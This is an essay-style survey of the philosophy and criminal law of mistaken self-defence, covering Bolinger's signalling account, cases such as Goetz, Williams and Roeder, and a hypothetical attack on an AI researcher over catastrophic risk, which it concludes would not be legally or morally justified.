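Philosophers on both sides sometimes claim that common opinion agrees with them. Olsen, García Olier and Willemsen (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments in *The Folk Ethics of Self-Defense*. Participants read about an aggressor who points a gun at someone and says he will kill him. In some versions the gun is loaded, and in others it is not, though the defender reasonably believes that it is. The defender kills the aggressor. Participants rated the killing from 1 (clearly impermissible) to 9 (clearly permissible).

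| Design | Participants | Mean rating, genuine threat | Mean rating, apparent threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract story, each person saw one version | 202 | 7.73 | 7.28 |
| Three detailed stories, each person saw one version of one story | 331 | 7.64 | 7.43 |
| Three detailed stories, each person saw both versions of one story | 350 | 8.07 | 7.46 |

The ratings for apparent threats stayed well above the midpoint of 5, but they should have fallen below it if most people were objectivists. Whether the threat was real made a small difference, which was statistically significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second. Olsen and colleagues added the third because objectivists might say that people see the importance of a real threat only when they compare the real and apparent versions directly. The comparison widened the gap, but participants still thought that killing the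 man with the empty gun was permissible.

An objectivist could say that participants meant only that the defender deserved no blame. The first two experiments asked about blame separately, and people's comments in a pilot study suggested that they understood the difference between blame and permissibility. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because someone can understand the difference and still use "permissible" to mean something like "a reasonable thing to do, given what he knew". McMahan agrees that the killing was reasonable in that sense.

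The results also cover a narrow range of cases. The aggressor was always at fault for seeming dangerous, and the defender's belief was always reasonable. No participant considered anyone like the murderer's twin, let alone a foreman building a dam that most engineers think is safe. Olsen and colleagues recruited English speakers in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They left out Americans because they thought American views on guns and self-defence were too polarised.

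Olsen and colleagues say they are not trying to answer the ethical question by experiment, and a larger or more varied sample would not answer it either. Surveys show what people believe about killing, and the majority can be wrong about a moral question. The findings weaken any argument for objectivism that relies on it being common sense. They do not affect McMahan's argument about ignorance, which never relied on popular opinion.

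### The dam

On the objectivist view, the resident may injure the foreman if the dam will in fact burst and the other conditions hold, and not otherwise, whatever the hundred engineers believe. McMahan agrees with Ferzan that risk is a matter of what people know, and that the objective probability of a harm is either zero or one. On that understanding, 50% and 0.5% both measure the engineers' ignorance. For the objectivist, their disagreement affects only whether the resident would have an excuse.

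McMahan says that defenders can often find out afterwards whether they were justified, but the resident might never find out. If injuring the foreman stops the project, nobody will fill the reservoir or learn whether the higher wall would have held. She could learn that she was right about the geology only if the company finished the dam despite her attack, which would then have protected no one.

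The foreman can't be sure whether he may resist, either. If the dam is sound, he may resist and the police may help him. If it will burst, he might be liable to defensive harm on McMahan's account, even though he reasonably trusts ninety engineers who say it is safe. He and the resident might then fight each other, each with a good excuse, and the police would know no better than they do which one is in the wrong.

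On Quong's account, if the resident justifies using force by saying that the foreman has lost his right not to be harmed, and the dam is sound, she is liable and others may stop her by force. If she instead says that a thousand lives outweigh one man's right, she does not assume that he has lost any right, so the account does not make her liable. Clark objects that it would be perverse if a would-be defender could protect herself from the police by claiming to be saving more people.

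If permission depends on the evidence, the engineers' disagreement becomes central. In the gun case people may have different evidence, since a bystander might know that the gun is empty, but at the dam everybody can see the same measurements. If those measurements justify the resident in using force, they justify her neighbours too, and if they do not, even the ten frightened engineers have no permission. Ferzan would deny the resident a right of self-defence before considering the measurements, because the foreman is not culpable. Bare belief would be a hopeless standard, because it would permit the resident to attack the foreman and a neighbour who trusts the ninety to attack the resident.

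The engineers disagree about what the measurements support, so the resident cannot simply consult the evidence to learn whether she may act. Frowe objected to objectivism that a defender cannot tell which situation she is in, and neither can a resident who has to decide whether the data favour the ten or the ninety. She is in a slightly better position if she is not an engineer. Most of her evidence is then what the engineers tell her, and she can easily understand that ninety of the hundred people who have studied the dam think it is very probably safe.

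## When is a mistaken belief in a threat reasonable?

Some defenders who mistakenly harm an innocent person seem to have wronged him, while others do not, even if both acted on good evidence. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, illustrates this puzzle with a pair of cases. In Stalker, Dahlia is walking home alone at night when she notices an imposing man, Alex, behind her. He stops when she stops, follows when she walks faster, and rushes at her when she turns down an alley. She uses a stun gun on him when he is an arm's length away, but he only wanted to scare her.

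In Testimony, an extraordinarily reliable source tells a dignitary that a man called Alishan is a skilled assassin who intends to kill her. If that were true, she could survive only by disabling him before he attacked. The source is wrong, but when Alishan walks up to shake her hand, she uses a stun gun on him.

Most people think Alex has no right to complain but Alishan has a serious complaint. The dignitary is not to blame, but she owes Alishan an apology and compensation. The strength of the evidence cannot explain the difference, because the dignitary's evidence may well be stronger than Dahlia's. The usual theories of liability do not explain it either, since Dahlia's force was neither necessary nor proportionate when Alex was only going to frighten her. McMahan and Quong add a clause that makes people liable if they are responsible for seeming dangerous. Bolinger asks why that should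 be so, since causing a false belief is an odd way to lose a right as important as the right not to be injured.

### Sharing the risk of mistakes

Her explanation can be laid out in steps:

1. People who live close together sometimes have to decide whether to use force before they can know whether a threat is real.
2. If everyone relies on private judgement, those who worry least about hurting innocent people will defend themselves soonest and be safest. Careful people will face more danger, and groups that others find suspicious will suffer the most mistakes.
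3. This is an unfair way to distribute the risk of wrongful harm, and the people who bear most of it have a complaint against everyone else.
4. Nobody can fix the problem alone, but a shared rule can, so people have a duty to cooperate in one.
5. The rule must tell defenders when they may act, and it must let well-meaning people avoid looking like attackers. So it has to rely on conduct that others can see and that everyone knows to avoid, such as aiming a gun at someone.
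6. A person who could easily have avoided such conduct cannot fairly demand that others run extra risks for his sake.
7. So a defender who mistakenly but carefully acts on that conduct does not violate his rights.

Bolinger calls this kind of conduct an assumptive signal, and it need not be deliberate. Someone who wears a red polo shirt and khaki trousers in a Target store, where the staff dress that way, signals that he works there. But if he is also carrying bags from several other shops, nobody should assume that he works there. Similarly, a defender may not rely on a signal of aggression if she has evidence that undermines it.

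Bolinger assumes, as objectivists do, that rights depend on the facts, but she concludes that reasonable mistakes are permissible, not merely excusable. In *Rewriting Rights*, a book published under her later name, Jorgensen, she compares the problem to safe driving. Even if each driver does her best, there will be too many crashes unless everyone follows common rules.

The last step is the most doubtful. Even if society needs a rule and Alex broke it, it doesn't obviously follow that he has lost his right not to be injured, rather than just owing Dahlia an apology. Bolinger answers that the rule works only if defenders can rely on it. If people who send false signals could still claim compensation, careful defenders would keep hesitating. That is a good reason for a legal rule, but some people will doubt that a rule's usefulness can settle what rights a person has.

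### Widely shared beliefs

A signal must also meet several moral conditions. It must be public knowledge in the community that the conduct makes a person vulnerable to defensive harm, and every member must usually be able to avoid the conduct without undue burden. Nobody has to give up a permissible way of life to avoid frightening people, so wearing a hoodie cannot count as a signal, even in a town where everyone is afraid of hoodies.

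Bolinger developed these conditions partly in response to racial bias. *Reasonable mistakes and regulative norms* (Bolinger 2017) contrasts two real defenders. Edmund Joubran, a shop clerk, shot and killed a robber whose gun turned out to be a realistic toy. Anthony Simon shot his neighbour, Steffen Wong, during an argument because he wrongly believed that Wong was a martial artist who could kill him with his bare hands. Simon believed this because Wong was Asian.

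Simon's belief was a crude stereotype, but more ordinary biases can lead to the same kind of mistake. In *Implicit Bias, Self-Defence, and the Reasonable Person*, Holroyd and Picinali describe experiments in which people had to decide quickly whether to shoot a man in a picture who was holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone. Participants in the United States and the United Kingdom shot unarmed men more readily when the men were black. The bias often affects people who reject racism, and many writers think that merely having it is not culpable. Holroyd and Picinali argue that a belief formed this way is still defective, because a distorted perception does not justify a belief. It is therefore a bad reason to hurt somebody, even if the person who holds it is blameless.

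A defender might instead appeal to accurate statistics. In another of Bolinger's cases, a woman is withdrawing cash in a motel lobby at night. She knows that black men commit most of the muggings at cash machines in the area. A black man called Avon hurries in from the rain and reaches into his coat for his wallet. Taking him for a mugger, she uses a stun gun on him.

Bolinger (2019) argues in *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions* that crime statistics about a group are much weaker evidence about any one member than people think. In 2015 men committed about 80% of violent crimes in the United States. But even if a different man had committed each crime, only about 0.6% of men (955,000 of roughly 158 million) would have been violent that year, so learning that a stranger is a man should hardly change anyone's confidence that he is about to attack. Even if the statistics were stronger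 evidence, relying on them would create another problem. A person who looks dangerous to one stranger because of his race looks dangerous to many others, in shops, hotels and taxis, so the same people would bear the risk of mistakes everywhere they went.

Avon could avoid alarming anyone only by staying away from cash machines or by not being black, and no one can fairly ask either of him. By contrast, a man who puts on a violent gang's jacket has chosen to tell people that he belongs to it, so he has less standing to complain if they believe him. Bolinger thinks that where bias is so widespread that no rule based on evidence can be made fair, we would have to accept a strict rule that permits no mistakes.

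### Sincere, coherent and reasonable

Simon may have sincerely believed that he was in danger. Sincerity is easy to achieve, however, and it gives the person on the other end of the gun no protection. (The criminal law has its own disputes about whether an honest belief is enough.)

His beliefs could also have been coherent, in that they supported one another. If Wong was a martial artist, his hands were dangerous, and if he was dangerous and angry, an attack was likely. But this reasoning rested on an assumption that had nothing to do with how Wong behaved. Coherence limits how a person may move from one belief to the next, but it allows almost any starting point. This is also true when beliefs are expressed as probabilities, so the sceptics and the worried experts on AI can all update correctly on the same evidence and still be far apart.

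A reasonable belief has to meet the standard of care that others may demand of someone who is about to harm them. Bolinger's version of this standard is strict. The dignitary's belief is sincere, coherent and supported by her evidence, but Bolinger calls her mistake rational rather than reasonable because Alishan did nothing to invite it. Frowe would presumably disagree, since on her account only the defender's reasonable beliefs about the danger matter. One attraction of Bolinger's view is that it separates two easily confused questions, whether the defender was thinking well and whether her target should bear the harm if she was wrong.

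### Objections to the signalling account

Bolinger's account seems harsh on people who alarm others by accident. In Bolinger's Parking Garage case, Aston walks quickly behind a lone woman at night because his car is parked just past hers. The woman uses a stun gun on him, and Bolinger counts her mistake as reasonable because he could easily have slowed down or taken another route. In *The Bluff*, Kimberly Kessler Ferzan (2017) defends a narrower view, on which people forfeit their rights only if they culpably cause the false belief. Aston would probably keep his rights on that view, because he was only thoughtless.

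Bolinger replies that she aims to distribute risk fairly, not to track blame, and that defenders cannot see into other people's minds. She accepts some hard consequences. If a villain holds a man's family hostage to make him threaten a stranger, the man is still vulnerable to defence unless the stranger knows about the coercion. A visitor from a community without guns who points one at somebody without understanding what it means is also vulnerable. But both may keep some permission to defend themselves, because their lack of fault still matters to that question.

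Another objection is that the account still relies on vague judgements about what counts as a reasonable effort to get better evidence, or an undue cost. Bolinger concedes this but thinks the new questions are easier, because they concern general rules and we can draw on existing work on the value of information.

Policing provides good evidence that conduct is often more ambiguous than the examples suggest. In *Defensive Killing by Police*, Page (2023) retells an American customs officer's story about a man in a parked car. The officer asked whether he had any guns, and the man suddenly leaned forward and opened the glove compartment, where he kept a pistol. The officer was about to shoot when the man froze. He was innocent and was apparently answering the question. Drawing on Bolinger's work, Page thinks that a rule allowing officers to shoot at a suspicious movement is defensible when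 they know a violent crime is in progress, but that the case for it is extremely weak in other encounters, even if the civilian is behaving aggressively.

### Lawful work that some people fear

The dam foreman has not signaled aggression. He goes to work every day at a permitted site, and the public understands this to mean that he should be left alone. Laboratory staff doing lawful AI research are in the same position, though some people think their work could kill everyone.

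The resident who believes the ten engineers is in roughly the dignitary's position, but with worse evidence. She relies on what other people have told her, and most qualified people have told her the opposite. If the dignitary wrongs Alishan and the dam is sound, then the resident also wrongs the foreman.

The foreman differs from Alishan because his own work would cause the flood, and he may know that some engineers fear it. But Bolinger's test is whether the public recognises the conduct as making someone vulnerable to force, so knowing that some people are frightened is not enough. Otherwise a group that thinks vaccines are poison could make nurses who give them fair targets by publicising its belief. The test of undue cost gives a less clear answer, because Bolinger protects only projects that do not involve violating or threatening other people's rights, and the experts disagree about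 whether the dam or the research does so.

Signals also depend on experience. People have learned that aiming a gun often comes before shooting, and a sign that keeps proving false stops being useful evidence. Nobody has seen a series of AI projects end in catastrophe, so people have no such pattern to learn from.

Force against the foreman might still be permissible if the dam really were going to burst. Bolinger's rule permits force against a person who is in fact liable, with or without a signal, and the foreman might then be one of Bazargan's minimally responsible threateners. But the resident would be risking harm to the foreman with no protection if she were mistaken, and the responsibility would then be entirely hers.

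The rule covers only private force, so it does not leave society helpless against new dangers that nobody has learned to recognise. Governments can still inspect a dam or ban a line of research, and a ban would give everyone public notice before anyone enforced it.

### The duty to inquire

Even a clear signal does not make force permissible if the defender could get better evidence without unreasonable effort or risk, given the stakes. Otherwise, Bolinger argues, she would be asking someone else to risk injury to save herself a little trouble. A stronger signal can count as better evidence, so a defender who could easily wait for one is not permitted to act on a weaker one.

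Information is worth getting when it might change a decision and the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of getting it. Dahlia has perhaps two seconds, and trying to learn more might get her hurt. But suppose the resident could get an outside review in three months, and the reservoir will not start to fill for two years. Waiting for the review would not increase the risk of a flood. If the review has a one-in-ten chance of convincing her that the dam is safe, then by acting without it she accepts a one-in-ten chance of maiming a man she would otherwise have left alone.

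Bolinger, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, suggests that how much support a person needs before treating something as true depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A thousand possible deaths are a reason both to act in time and to find out whether the danger is real, particularly when inquiry causes no delay.

A mistake that would be excusable when someone has two seconds to decide may therefore be inexcusable after two years of public argument. By then the ten engineers have published their reasons and the ninety have answered them, so the resident has had a chance to read both. Reading only the ten would not satisfy her duty to inquire. Nor could she ignore the question for two years, attack in the week before the reservoir fills, and claim that she had no time to investigate.

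The duty to investigate has limits, since nobody can investigate forever and some disputes can't be resolved by investigating. If the engineers remain divided, the resident has done all the investigating anyone could ask of her. She still has to decide how much weight to give the opinions of the ninety engineers, which look very much like the undermining evidence that Bolinger says a defender must not have.

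### Iraq in 2003

The claims about Iraqi weapons are an example in which the defender is a government. The United States and Britain said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones, and they made this a main ground for invading. Many officials in countries that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons. But American agencies disagreed about the nuclear claim. State Department analysts doubted that Iraq had restarted its programme, and Energy Department specialists thought the aluminium tubes cited as evidence were probably for something else.

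United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by mid-February they had carried out more than 400 inspections. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, told the Security Council that his team had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began on 20 March. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

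The best case for the invaders is that Iraq resembled a robber with a toy gun. Its government had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived inspectors in the 1990s, and the Security Council had publicly warned it of serious consequences. Iraq could have avoided all of this. On Bolinger's account, this history looks like a strong signal, and it made suspicion reasonable in 2002.

It is much harder to defend acting on that suspicion in March 2003, when inspectors were in the country collecting better evidence. Waiting would have been difficult because a large army was standing by as summer approached, and Iraq had probably admitted the inspectors only because of that army. Blix also said that Iraq had not accounted for some of its old weapons, and inspectors could never have proved that nothing was hidden. Even so, a few more months of inspections would have done far less harm than a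 war. The signal also came from Iraq's rulers, while many of the people the invasion killed were conscripts and civilians who had no part in sending it.

The leaders who ordered the invasion of Iraq may well have been sincere, and their beliefs may have been coherent. In January 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, suggested that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence could itself be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. That was possible, but if finding weapons would have strengthened the case for war, finding none after a serious search had to weaken it at least slightly. Someone who counts both results as evidence of a threat is no longer testing whether the threat exists, however many inspections take place.

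## What does the criminal law ask of a mistaken defender?

Criminal courts regularly try people who used force against a threat that did not exist. English law requires only that such a defendant honestly believed in the threat, while most American states also require reasonable grounds for the belief.

### England and the honest belief

The English rule comes from the case of Gladstone Williams, who saw a man struggling with a youth in the street and punched the man, thinking he was stopping an assault. The man had seen the youth rob a woman and was trying to hold him. In 1983 the Court of Appeal quashed Williams's conviction. The judges reasoned that assault requires an intent to use unlawful force, and that someone who believes in facts that would make his force lawful lacks that intent, however poor his reasons for the belief. The Privy Council, Jamaica's final court of appeal, took the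 same view in *Beckford v R* (1987), the appeal of a police officer who had shot a man dead.

*Self-Defense and the Mistaken Racist* (Garvey, 2008) quotes both judgments and the reactions of English scholars. Andrew Ashworth wrote that the defence succeeds "no matter how outlandish that belief may have been". Andrew Simester called the reasoning unsound. The reasoning treats the absence of a threat as part of the crime, so that a mistake about the threat is a mistake about the crime. Someone who thinks the crime is just intentionally hitting a person, and that self-defence is a separate permission, can reasonably demand more than belief from anyone who claims that permission.

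Section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 put the rule into statute. If a belief is unreasonable, jurors may doubt that the defendant held it. But if they accept that he did, he may rely on it, unless he was mistaken because he had chosen to get drunk or take drugs. The jury must also decide whether his force was reasonable in the circumstances as he believed them to be, so a man who honestly but wrongly thinks that a stranger is about to slap him may not stab the stranger.

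The rule is stricter outside criminal trials. In 2015 a London police marksman known as W80 shot dead a man in a car during an operation to foil a prisoner's escape. He said he thought the man was reaching for a gun, but the man was unarmed. Prosecutors brought no charges, but the police watchdog ordered misconduct proceedings. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that the misconduct panel should apply the civil courts' test, under which a mistaken belief must be both honest and reasonable. An officer could therefore be innocent of any crime and still lose his job over the same shot. That makes sense if the honest-belief rule determines who deserves punishment, not whether the shooting was acceptable. In October 2025 the government announced that it would move misconduct panels to the criminal test.

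Some lawyers doubted that the rule was compatible with the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Simons (2008), in *Self-Defense: Reasonable Beliefs or Reasonable Self-Control?*, notes that Ashworth doubted it because the European Court of Human Rights had spoken of beliefs held "for good reason". In 2016 that court considered the death of Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police had mistaken for a suicide bomber, and concluded that the English test did not differ significantly from its own.

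### What "reasonable" means in New York

Simons cites a count that found that only four American jurisdictions use a purely subjective test. The best-known case on the majority rule began in December 1984, when Bernhard Goetz shot four young men on a New York subway train after one of them asked him for five dollars. None had shown a weapon. Goetz told the police he was certain that they had no gun, but he had been injured in a mugging three years earlier and feared being maimed.

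The prosecutor told the grand jury to ask whether Goetz had behaved like a reasonable man in his situation. Two lower courts thought this instruction was wrong and dismissed the main charges. New York's statute permits deadly force when a person "reasonably believes" that he needs it, and the courts took this to mean whatever seemed reasonable to Goetz himself.

In *People v Goetz*, New York's highest court rejected the reading that a defender's belief need only seem reasonable to him. Chief Judge Wachtler (1986) pointed out that everyone finds their own beliefs reasonable, so on that reading the word "reasonably" would add almost nothing. A defendant could go free however bizarre his thinking, and citizens would set their own standards for using force. Wachtler also cited a much older New York case in which the court had refused to accept a belief based on "mere fear or fancy or remote hearsay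 information or a delusion pure and simple".

The reasonable person still shares much of the defendant's situation. Wachtler held that jurors should consider what the defendant knew about the other person, the size and strength of everyone involved, and any past experience that could give the defendant good reason to expect an attack. This included Goetz's earlier mugging. But even if jurors accepted that he was truly afraid, they still had to ask whether a reasonable person with the same history could have believed what he believed. An abstract held by NCJRS, the US government's library of criminal justice research, calls this a hybrid of objective and subjective standards and criticises the court's reading of the statute.

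After the ruling, Goetz went to trial, and a jury acquitted him of every charge except illegal possession of a gun. According to Garvey, the jurors never reached the question of self-defence, because they did not think he had intended to kill. Goetz had paralysed one of the four men, who won a civil judgment of $43 million against him in 1996.

### Rules between acquittal and murder

In New York a mistaken defender has either a complete defence or none. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state legislatures, grades his liability by how careless he was. Section 3.04 requires only that he believed the force was immediately necessary. Under section 3.09, if he was negligent in forming that belief, or in failing to learn something that mattered, he loses the defence against charges that require only negligence. If he was reckless, he also loses it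 against charges that require only recklessness. Someone who kills because of a negligent mistake can therefore be guilty of negligent homicide, and someone who kills because of a reckless one can be guilty of manslaughter, but neither is guilty of murder.

Other states reach a middle result through imperfect self-defence, which reduces the crime without excusing it. Under the definition in the Kansas Courts' *State v Qualls* (2013), a person is guilty of voluntary manslaughter if he kills intentionally because he honestly but unreasonably believes that he must use deadly force against an aggressor's imminent unlawful force.

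German law is much closer to objectivism. Funk (2019) explains in *Questions of Value* that force counts as justified self-defence only if there really is an attack. A person who wrongly thinks he is under attack therefore acts unlawfully, and the person he attacks may fight back. But German courts regard the mistaken defender as someone who was trying to obey the law and misread the facts. By analogy with section 16 of the criminal code, they do not convict him of an intentional crime, though they can convict him of a negligent one. Most German scholars reject the English rule, partly because they think it is unfair to the person wrongly identified as an attacker.

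The table shows the usual result when a mistaken defender kills someone, assuming the force would have been lawful if the facts had been as he believed.

| The mistake | England | New York | Model Penal Code | Kansas | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and reasonable | Acquittal | Acquittal | Acquittal | Acquittal | Acquittal |
| Honest but negligent | Acquittal | No defence | Negligent homicide | Voluntary manslaughter | Negligent killing |
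| Honest but reckless | Acquittal | No defence | Manslaughter | Voluntary manslaughter | Negligent killing |

Garvey points out that it is odd to call a belief reckless. On one interpretation, a defendant with a reckless belief thinks he is under attack but also suspects that he may not be. That state of mind is unusual in a dark alley, but it should be common when experts disagree about whether a threat exists. The resident in the dam case cannot claim that she never considered she might be wrong, because ninety engineers have told her that she probably is.

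### Fairness to the defendant, protection for the victim

Garvey tests the reasonable-belief rule on an imaginary defendant modelled on Goetz. The man fires once and kills someone. He honestly believes that he is about to be killed, but only because he is a racist and the other man is black. He would go free in England, but in New York he would have no defence if the jury found his belief unreasonable.

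Garvey thinks a liberal state should acquit a defender whose racism led him to believe he was about to be killed. He argues that we can choose what we do but not what we believe at a given moment, and that only a saint or a fool would ignore such a belief. If the state convicts this man but acquits someone whose identical fear had a better source, it seems to be punishing the first man for his racism. A liberal state may punish people for choosing to do harm that the law forbids, but not for having bad beliefs or a bad character.

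One objection to an honest-belief rule is that it leaves innocent people at the mercy of anyone who is easily frightened. Garvey replies that a stricter rule, which also requires the belief to be reasonable, does not protect them any better. Someone who is sure that he is about to die will shoot under either rule. The stricter rule deters only a defender who thinks that his own belief is unreasonable, and a person who thought that would probably not hold the belief.

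This reply is strongest when the defender has only seconds to decide. With more time, the rule could affect him before he is convinced, because knowing that a jury will examine his grounds gives him a reason to check them by asking questions or waiting for a report. Checking is an action, so the state can require it without policing anyone's beliefs, just as it requires drivers to look before they turn. Garvey leaves room for this, because he allows that a defendant might forfeit his defence if he came to his belief by culpably breaking some other duty that the state may enforce. He considers duties not to be a racist, not to adopt beliefs for racist reasons and not to choose to remain a racist, and he thinks that a liberal state can enforce none of them. He also does not argue that legislatures should abolish the reasonable-belief rule.

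The Model Penal Code seems the fairest compromise because it punishes a careless person for carelessness without treating him as a murderer. Section 3.09 also expressly covers a person who carelessly fails to learn relevant facts, which comes close to a legal duty to inquire. Unlike the English rule, German law gives the innocent victim a finding that the attack on him was unlawful, even if the attacker is not to blame.

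### Imminence and unlawfulness

Whether a mistaken belief must be reasonable or only honest matters only if the belief, had it been true, would have given the defendant a defence. *The Rhetoric of Self-Defense* (Kim, 2008) presents the standard American definition, which requires a reasonable belief that force is necessary to protect oneself from another person's imminent use of unlawful force. Kim thinks most people understand this definition through the story of a murderous stranger who suddenly attacks someone walking innocently down the street. The imminence and unlawfulness requirements exclude most threats that do not resemble that story.

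Ferzan defends the imminence requirement because it separates real aggression from threats that are only potential. Critics of the requirement answer that the test should be whether the defender must act now, even if the harm would come later. They often cite women who kill violent partners, since a woman who waits for the next beating may not be able to stop it. Some legal systems partly agree with the critics. The Model Penal Code's phrase "immediately necessary" refers to the timing of the response, and the judges in *Beckford* accepted that a man need not wait for his assailant to strike first. In Germany an attack is imminent once delay would make the defence less likely to work or more dangerous for the defender, though some commentators limit this to the narrow final phase of an attacker's preparations.

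A German case from 2003 tested that limit. A woman had killed her husband in his sleep after he had abused her and her daughters for more than a decade. The Federal Court of Justice accepted that the family lived in continuing danger, and it considered whether she might be excused by necessity, which requires a danger rather than an attack. But it held that a danger of this kind can always be averted in other ways, including by going to the authorities. The ruling seems harsh, because she had been to a women's shelter before and he had threatened to harm her and the children if she ever left again. A court that takes this view of a man with a long record of violence is unlikely to be more lenient toward someone who acts against a danger that nobody has yet experienced.

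The imminence requirement screens out speculative threats for practical reasons. When an attack is about to happen, the defender has little left to predict. A threat several years away depends on a chain of predictions, any of which may be wrong, and it leaves time for the police, the courts or a legislature to act. Kim argues that preventing harm in general is the state's job under the social contract, which leaves private people little room to use force. But the requirement will sometimes rule out force against a real threat. If the last chance to prevent a disaster comes long before the disaster, and the government has wrongly decided that there is no danger, nobody may lawfully use force while it could still help.

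The other person's force must also be unlawful, though it need not be criminal. German law allows self-defence against a child or a drunk, but some German scholars would now deny the full right against a person who is taking proper care. Their view would protect the careful driver and probably the dam foreman. Mistakes about the law do not usually help a defendant either. If Williams had understood that he was watching a citizen's arrest but thought such arrests were illegal, he could not have relied on the mistake. Section 3.09 of the Model Penal Code expressly provides the same rule. The resident knows that the foreman has a permit, and her opinion that the company should never have received it is no defence. She could reply that the permit does not allow the company to drown the town's residents, but a court might agree with her and still find that the foreman was not about to drown them.

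### Killers of abortion doctors

The closest precedents for a defence based on a contested belief are the US trials of people who killed abortion doctors and claimed to be protecting unborn children. The fullest judgment is the Kansas Supreme Court's *State v Roeder* (2014). In 2009 Scott Roeder killed a doctor in Wichita who had abortions scheduled for the following day. Roeder admitted the killing, and the jury convicted him of premeditated murder. He argued on appeal that the trial judge should have let him rely on necessity, defence of others and imperfect defence of others.

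The court did not decide whether Kansas recognises a general defence of necessity, because Roeder's claim failed even the four-part test he had proposed.

- He had to have chosen the lesser evil. The court compared a premeditated murder with the harm that it thought the law recognised, which was at most a failure to follow the regulations on abortion. A jury had recently acquitted the doctor on 19 misdemeanour charges of that kind. Roeder's belief that abortion is murder was a religious and moral view, and Kansas law did not share it.
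- The harm had to be imminent. The abortions were some 22 hours away, and Roeder had first decided about 16 years earlier that he would have to kill the doctor.
- He had to have reasonably expected that his act would prevent the harm. The court thought that he arguably met this requirement.
- He had to have had no legal alternative. Roeder had testified that he had persuaded some women outside the clinic not to have abortions, and the court added that he could have distributed literature or continued to protest lawfully.

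Roeder's claim of defence of others failed because the harm he feared lay in the future. He also claimed imperfect defence of others, arguing that an honest belief was enough because that defence exists for people whose beliefs are unreasonable. The court answered that the defence covers an unreasonable belief only in circumstances that would justify deadly force if they existed, and the circumstances Roeder believed in would not have justified it. Even if he was right about the next day's schedule, the doctor was doing nothing unlawful under Kansas law and was not about to harm anybody that morning. The trial judge could therefore exclude evidence meant to show that Roeder's belief was sincere, since sincerity would not have helped him.

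Other courts have reached similar results. In *Hill v State* (1996), Florida's Supreme Court refused a necessity defence to a man who had killed a clinic doctor and a volunteer, because a legal abortion is not a harm the defence recognises. Past Paper Hero's student brief *State v. Ordway* summarises a Kansas case in which a man claimed imperfect defence of others because of psychotic delusions. The court upheld his convictions for second-degree murder.

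None of these courts decided when human life begins. They didn't need to, because the law already contained an answer and they would not let a defendant replace it with his own. Their reasoning fits abortion better than AI in one respect. Roeder's opponents mostly agreed with him about what would happen the next day but disagreed about its moral importance, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about what will happen. The law would clearly count the death of everyone on Earth as a harm.

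### A defence based on long-term AI risk

Suppose someone injures or kills an AI researcher and says he was defending humanity from a catastrophe some years away. What follows is an inference from the rules above, not a report of any court's decision.

In England the prosecution would not have to show that his belief was unreasonable, but the jury would have to consider whether his force was reasonable in the circumstances as he believed them to be. He believed that his victim's lawful work was contributing to a disaster years away. He had time to use other means, and her colleagues would probably have carried on without her. A conviction seems almost certain even on his own account of the facts.

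He would do no better in New York. A jury might well find his fear reasonable in light of the surveys of AI researchers. But the statute requires him to believe that this particular person was using or about to use unlawful deadly force and that he had to use deadly force to stop her, and no survey of experts supports that belief.

He might hope that the Model Penal Code or a state with imperfect self-defence would reduce the crime to manslaughter. The Kansas ruling suggests they would not, since a distant danger from lawful work would not justify deadly force even if he were right about it. A judge who followed *Roeder* could bar him from calling experts on AI risk to support his sincerity, so the jury might hear little about the experts' dispute. He would also struggle to meet the one requirement of necessity that Roeder arguably met, because harming one researcher would be very unlikely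 to prevent the catastrophe.

A German court would probably say that there was no attack, at most a danger, and that the authorities were available to deal with it. The lenient treatment of factual mistakes would not help him, because it applies only to people who imagine facts that would have justified what they did.

The rules would produce different verdicts only if he made a different kind of mistake. Suppose he sincerely but unreasonably believed that a particular researcher was about to release, within minutes, a system that would kill everyone, and that he could stop her only by force. An English jury might have to acquit him if it accepted that his belief was sincere. In New York he would have no defence, and under the Model Penal Code or in Germany he could be guilty of a lesser crime. A dispute among experts about the next few decades gives nobody good grounds for such a belief.

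## Must a defender know of the threat, or is a high probability enough?

In criminal law, the main question is whether a defender believed in a threat and had good grounds for the belief. That question suits someone who has made up his mind, but in the dam case, a resident who trusts the ten worried engineers has a credence, or degree of confidence, of only 50% that the dam will burst. Some philosophers think she may use force only if her credence is above a fixed level. Others would weigh her credence against what is at stake. A few think that no credence is enough by itself, because a defender has to know that the threat is real.

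### A fixed level of confidence

Requiring certainty would be unreasonable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, we may drive a friend to the airport despite some risk of killing a pedestrian. The obvious alternative is to let a person act only if the chance that she will violate someone's rights is below some threshold. A defender would then have to be sufficiently confident that the target is liable, much as a criminal jury must find guilt proven beyond reasonable doubt.

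Courts seldom put a number on that standard. One way to set a number is to use the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it thinks guilt is at least ten times as likely as innocence, or about 91% likely. By this rule, the resident may not injure the foreman, because even the ten worried engineers put the chance of the dam bursting at only 50%.

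In *In Dubious Battle*, Lazar considers the jury standard as a possible rule for deontologists, who think it can be wrong to harm an innocent person even if the result would be better overall. He concludes that the standard faces "insurmountable obstacles". Some of the difficulties are easy to see. Suppose a man points a pistol at you and you think there is a 60% chance that it is loaded. If you needed to be 91% sure before defending yourself, you would have to let him pull the trigger. Juries can require more certainty because an acquittal does not usually get anyone killed.

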